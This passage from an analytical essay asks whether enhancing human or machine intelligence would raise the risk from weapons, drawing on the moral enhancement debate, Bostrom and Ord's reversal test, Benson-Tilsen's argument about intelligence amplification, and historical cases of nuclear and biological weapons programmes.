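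Premise 4 also makes moral enhancement a less reliable remedy than Persson and Savulescu suggest. If one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. A treatment that removed the wish from 99 per cent of them would leave 80. That would be a large improvement, but not enough if a single person could cause the catastrophe. The people who most needed the treatment would be the least likely to volunteer, which helps explain why Persson and Savulescu favoured making it compulsory in their 2008 paper. They admit that suitable techniques are not imminent and may come too late.

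The argument depends on a distinction between cognitive and moral enhancement, which Carter and Gordon reject in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They say that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which takes more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships collapse and he can't make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his mind isn't flourishing because he lacks wisdom. Since wisdom is also a moral good, they argue, anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement in this sense is partly aiming at moral enhancement, and the project is less risky than it looks.

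Carter and Gordon give a reasonable account of what people should aim for, but a company could sell a drug that improved memory and did nothing for wisdom. Such a drug could still speed up weapons research, even if Carter and Gordon might not call it full cognitive enhancement. Persson and Savulescu accept that moral improvement often needs better thinking, but they deny that thinking is enough, because people who know what is right often fail to do it.

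Harris, by contrast, worries that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even though causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that makes them choose well more often leaves them free. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment could fully determine those choices either. The first argument overlooks that how a treatment works may matter. Helping someone better appreciate other people's suffering seems different from making them feel sick whenever they think of violence.

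Persson and Savulescu (2016) add in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that effective moral enhancement requires moral reasoning. They also defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and block only atrocious ones. They say it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims would justify the restriction. Prisons and police forces have a similar justification, though they normally respond to what people have done or begun to do.

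*Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) distinguishes making people morally better from making them more motivated to be moral. The history of weapons shows why this distinction matters. The refugee physicists urged America to act because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first, and more altruistic physicists might have worked on a bomb just as hard. Aum Shinrikyo chose its members for their devotion, and stronger devotion to a bad cause would have made them more dangerous.

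Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, describes the debate as extremely polarised, with no consensus on any relevant aspect.

### The reversal test

People who fear cognitive enhancement may simply prefer things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord describe an experiment in which students were given either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord suspect that a similar bias lies behind many objections to cognitive enhancement, including the fear that cleverer people would be better at inventing weapons.

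Their test is to ask people who think that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Anyone who thinks that lowering it would also be bad has to explain why the present level can't be improved on. Only a few of the many possible levels are better than those on either side, so it would be a surprising coincidence if average human intelligence were at one of them.

Bostrom and Ord strengthen the test with a thought experiment. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, so people use a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. They argue that if becoming cleverer is good then, it would also have been good if the water had never been poisoned.

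This is a strong argument that intelligence is good overall, but a much weaker one about weapons. People would refuse to add poison because intelligence is useful for almost everything, not because they had worked out its effect on weapons. Persson and Savulescu could accept that less intelligent people would invent fewer weapons and still think lowering intelligence would be a terrible idea.

There is also a fairly good explanation for why a change in intelligence in either direction might increase the danger. Societies have adapted their laws and institutions to the weapons and people they already have, so it would be less of a coincidence if the present level were safer than a higher or lower one. If everyone became less intelligent, the people guarding existing arsenals would make more mistakes. A general rise in intelligence might let somebody invent new weapons before governments learned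 to control them.

Bostrom and Ord argue that society would go through the difficulties of adapting to enhanced intelligence only once, while the benefits would last. This argument works for their examples, such as rewriting school curricula and tax codes, but it is weaker for weapons, because a single catastrophe during the transition could do permanent damage. Their better reply to the argument from risk is that enhancement would also help people deal with natural pandemics and with threats nobody yet understands.

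The test is least decisive for large changes, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Clarke (2016) argues that it applies to fewer situations than they claimed, and that they overlooked a way for opponents to meet its burden of proof. The test is still a useful check on people who assume that present intelligence is the safest level.

### Do good outcomes need more ideas?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to make people more intelligent, starts from something close to premise 1 and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that good outcomes need more ideas because they are harder to achieve. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. If people already know enough to do harm but not yet enough to do the corresponding good, extra intelligence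 should help mainly with the good.

The disagreement is largely about how much would-be attackers can already do. Greater intelligence will create more attackers if many of these people fall just short of the ability they need, but it will mainly help defenders if most already have that ability or are held back by something else.

A bell curve shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose that an attack requires an IQ of 145 and inventing a defence against it requires 160. In a country of 100 million people with an average IQ of 100, about 135,000 people could carry out the attack and 3,200 could invent the defence. If everyone gained fifteen points, the number of able attackers would grow seventeenfold, to about 2.3 million, and the number of possible inventors forty-threefold, to about 135,000. The number of inventors would grow faster, but a defence has to be invented only once, while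 every additional person able to attack adds to the danger. The search for a defence would therefore be faster, but the danger would be greater until one was found.

Benson-Tilsen writes about the risk that an advanced AI kills everyone, and his reasoning applies only partly to weapons. He thinks advanced AI will probably lead to disaster even if its builders mean well, because nobody knows how to make it safe. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have to be built deliberately. He correctly notes that it is easier to make nuclear material melt down than to get useful energy from it, but this doesn't show that bombs are easier to build than reactors. The first reactor ran in 1942, more than two years before the first bomb. His argument fits biology better, since finding a vaccine can take far more medical knowledge than spreading a disease.

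He also argues that people get only one attempt at making advanced AI safe, so they must think the problem through in advance. Governments have usually had more than one attempt at controlling weapons, although a war with thousands of warheads might leave no second chance. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty after five states had the bomb, and tightened inspections after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

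Defences, too, can stall for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until the 1970s. Better vaccines helped, but eradication also took money, organisation and the cooperation of rival governments.

Benson-Tilsen has collected arguments against his own view, including the objection that people might become more capable without becoming wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength without an adult's self-control would be dangerous. He also notes that laws and social pressure may depend less on new ideas than research does, so raising intelligence could speed up risky research more than efforts to control it.

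A reader raised a related objection, that millions of people are already extremely intelligent and very few of them work on the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgement needs rare traits besides intelligence, and that people with those traits would still achieve more if they were more intelligent. That seems plausible, but it means the benefit depends on a small group, while the danger could come from a much larger one.

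He answers partly that everyone should have access to enhancement. Most people don't want anyone to build a dangerous technology, and a more capable majority could restrain the rest. This is a good reason to favor wide access over access for a privileged few. Such restraint works best where dangerous work is visible, as with a uranium enrichment plant, and less well where one person could do it unnoticed in an ordinary laboratory.

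### What the five explanations predict

The effect of higher intelligence depends on which explanation of the history of weapons is right, and on whose intelligence rises.

| Main constraint | Average intelligence rises | More exceptional people | Machine intelligence becomes cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | Many more people able to make known weapons | New weapons invented sooner | Both effects, probably faster |
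| Materials | Little change for nuclear weapons | Little change, unless someone finds a route that needs less material | Little change while governments guard stocks |
| Industry | Slow increase as more economies develop | Some increase through more efficient machines | Small at first, larger if machines also build factories |
| Organisation and practical skill | Moderate increase from quicker learners and better managers | Little change in badly run programmes | Large only if machines can teach skills and coordinate teams |
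| Chance discovery | Discoveries of all kinds come sooner | Long-missed discoveries come sooner | Much faster discovery, with less variety if systems share the same blind spots |

Even a small rise in average intelligence could add up across many people. Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's calculation that making ten million scientists each 1 per cent better at thinking would speed up science about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. In the economists' model of substitution, if thinking and all other inputs are equally important and equally plentiful, a 1 per cent improvement in thinking would raise output by about half a per cent. For a change this small, the result hardly depends on how easily one input can replace the other.

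Raw IQ scores rose by about fifteen points in fifty years, which offers a rough test of how a larger increase in intelligence would affect weapons development. Later nuclear weapons projects went worse than earlier ones, though they should have gone better if the rise had lowered the main barrier. This counts somewhat against intelligence as the main constraint on building a known weapon. The evidence is not decisive, because researchers dispute how much of the rise reflects greater problem-solving ability, and governments introduced treaties and export controls over the same period.

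Additional exceptional people would probably contribute most to invention, as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940, and less to an established programme that frightens its scientists or keeps them apart.

Cheap machine intelligence could increase both ordinary and exceptional ability much sooner than genetic enhancement could. Genetically enhanced children would take two decades to grow up, which would give governments time to adapt, but a company can make a new AI system available to millions of people in a day. Copies of one system are less independent than the same number of people. The laboratories that missed fission for four years shared one mistaken assumption, and a million copies of a program might share one too.

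### Inventing, building and using weapons

Intelligence matters most for inventing a weapon. Later builders can copy the idea without being nearly as clever, but they still need equipment, materials and skill. A state with good laboratories but too few experts could gain a lot from cheap machine intelligence, while a terrorist group without fissile material would gain little. A small group seeking biological weapons is more worrying because expertise might be the main thing it lacks, although chatbots from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory.

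Better reasoning could make a government more or less likely to use a weapon. It might help the government recognise a false alarm or foresee how a war would spread, but it might also help it find ways to gain from nuclear threats. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation is a much more obvious explanation for this than rising intelligence.

Greater intelligence would also help defenders, but unevenly. Faster research could produce new vaccines and treatments, though somebody would still have to manufacture and distribute them in time. Research has done much less to protect people from nuclear weapons. Governments and companies own most of the laboratories and factories, so they could use greater intelligence for defense more easily than small groups could. Those facilities would also help a government that wanted to build weapons.

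Machines would improve detection most where investigators have more information than they can examine. They could search far more trade records than human analysts can, which might have exposed A. Q. Khan's network earlier. They would help less in Iran, where inspectors can't enter the main sites. In the Soviet case, Western governments mainly lacked a witness until a scientist defected. People running hidden programmes could also use the same machines to conceal evidence.

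Political restraint depends even less on intelligence alone. Leaders who reason well may see that a bomb would bring sanctions or an attack, as Taiwanese officials did when faced with American demands in 1977. They may also decide, as Pakistan's leaders did, that a bomb is worth those risks. Around 1970, American and Soviet leaders both had capable scientists advising them, yet they made opposite choices about biological weapons.
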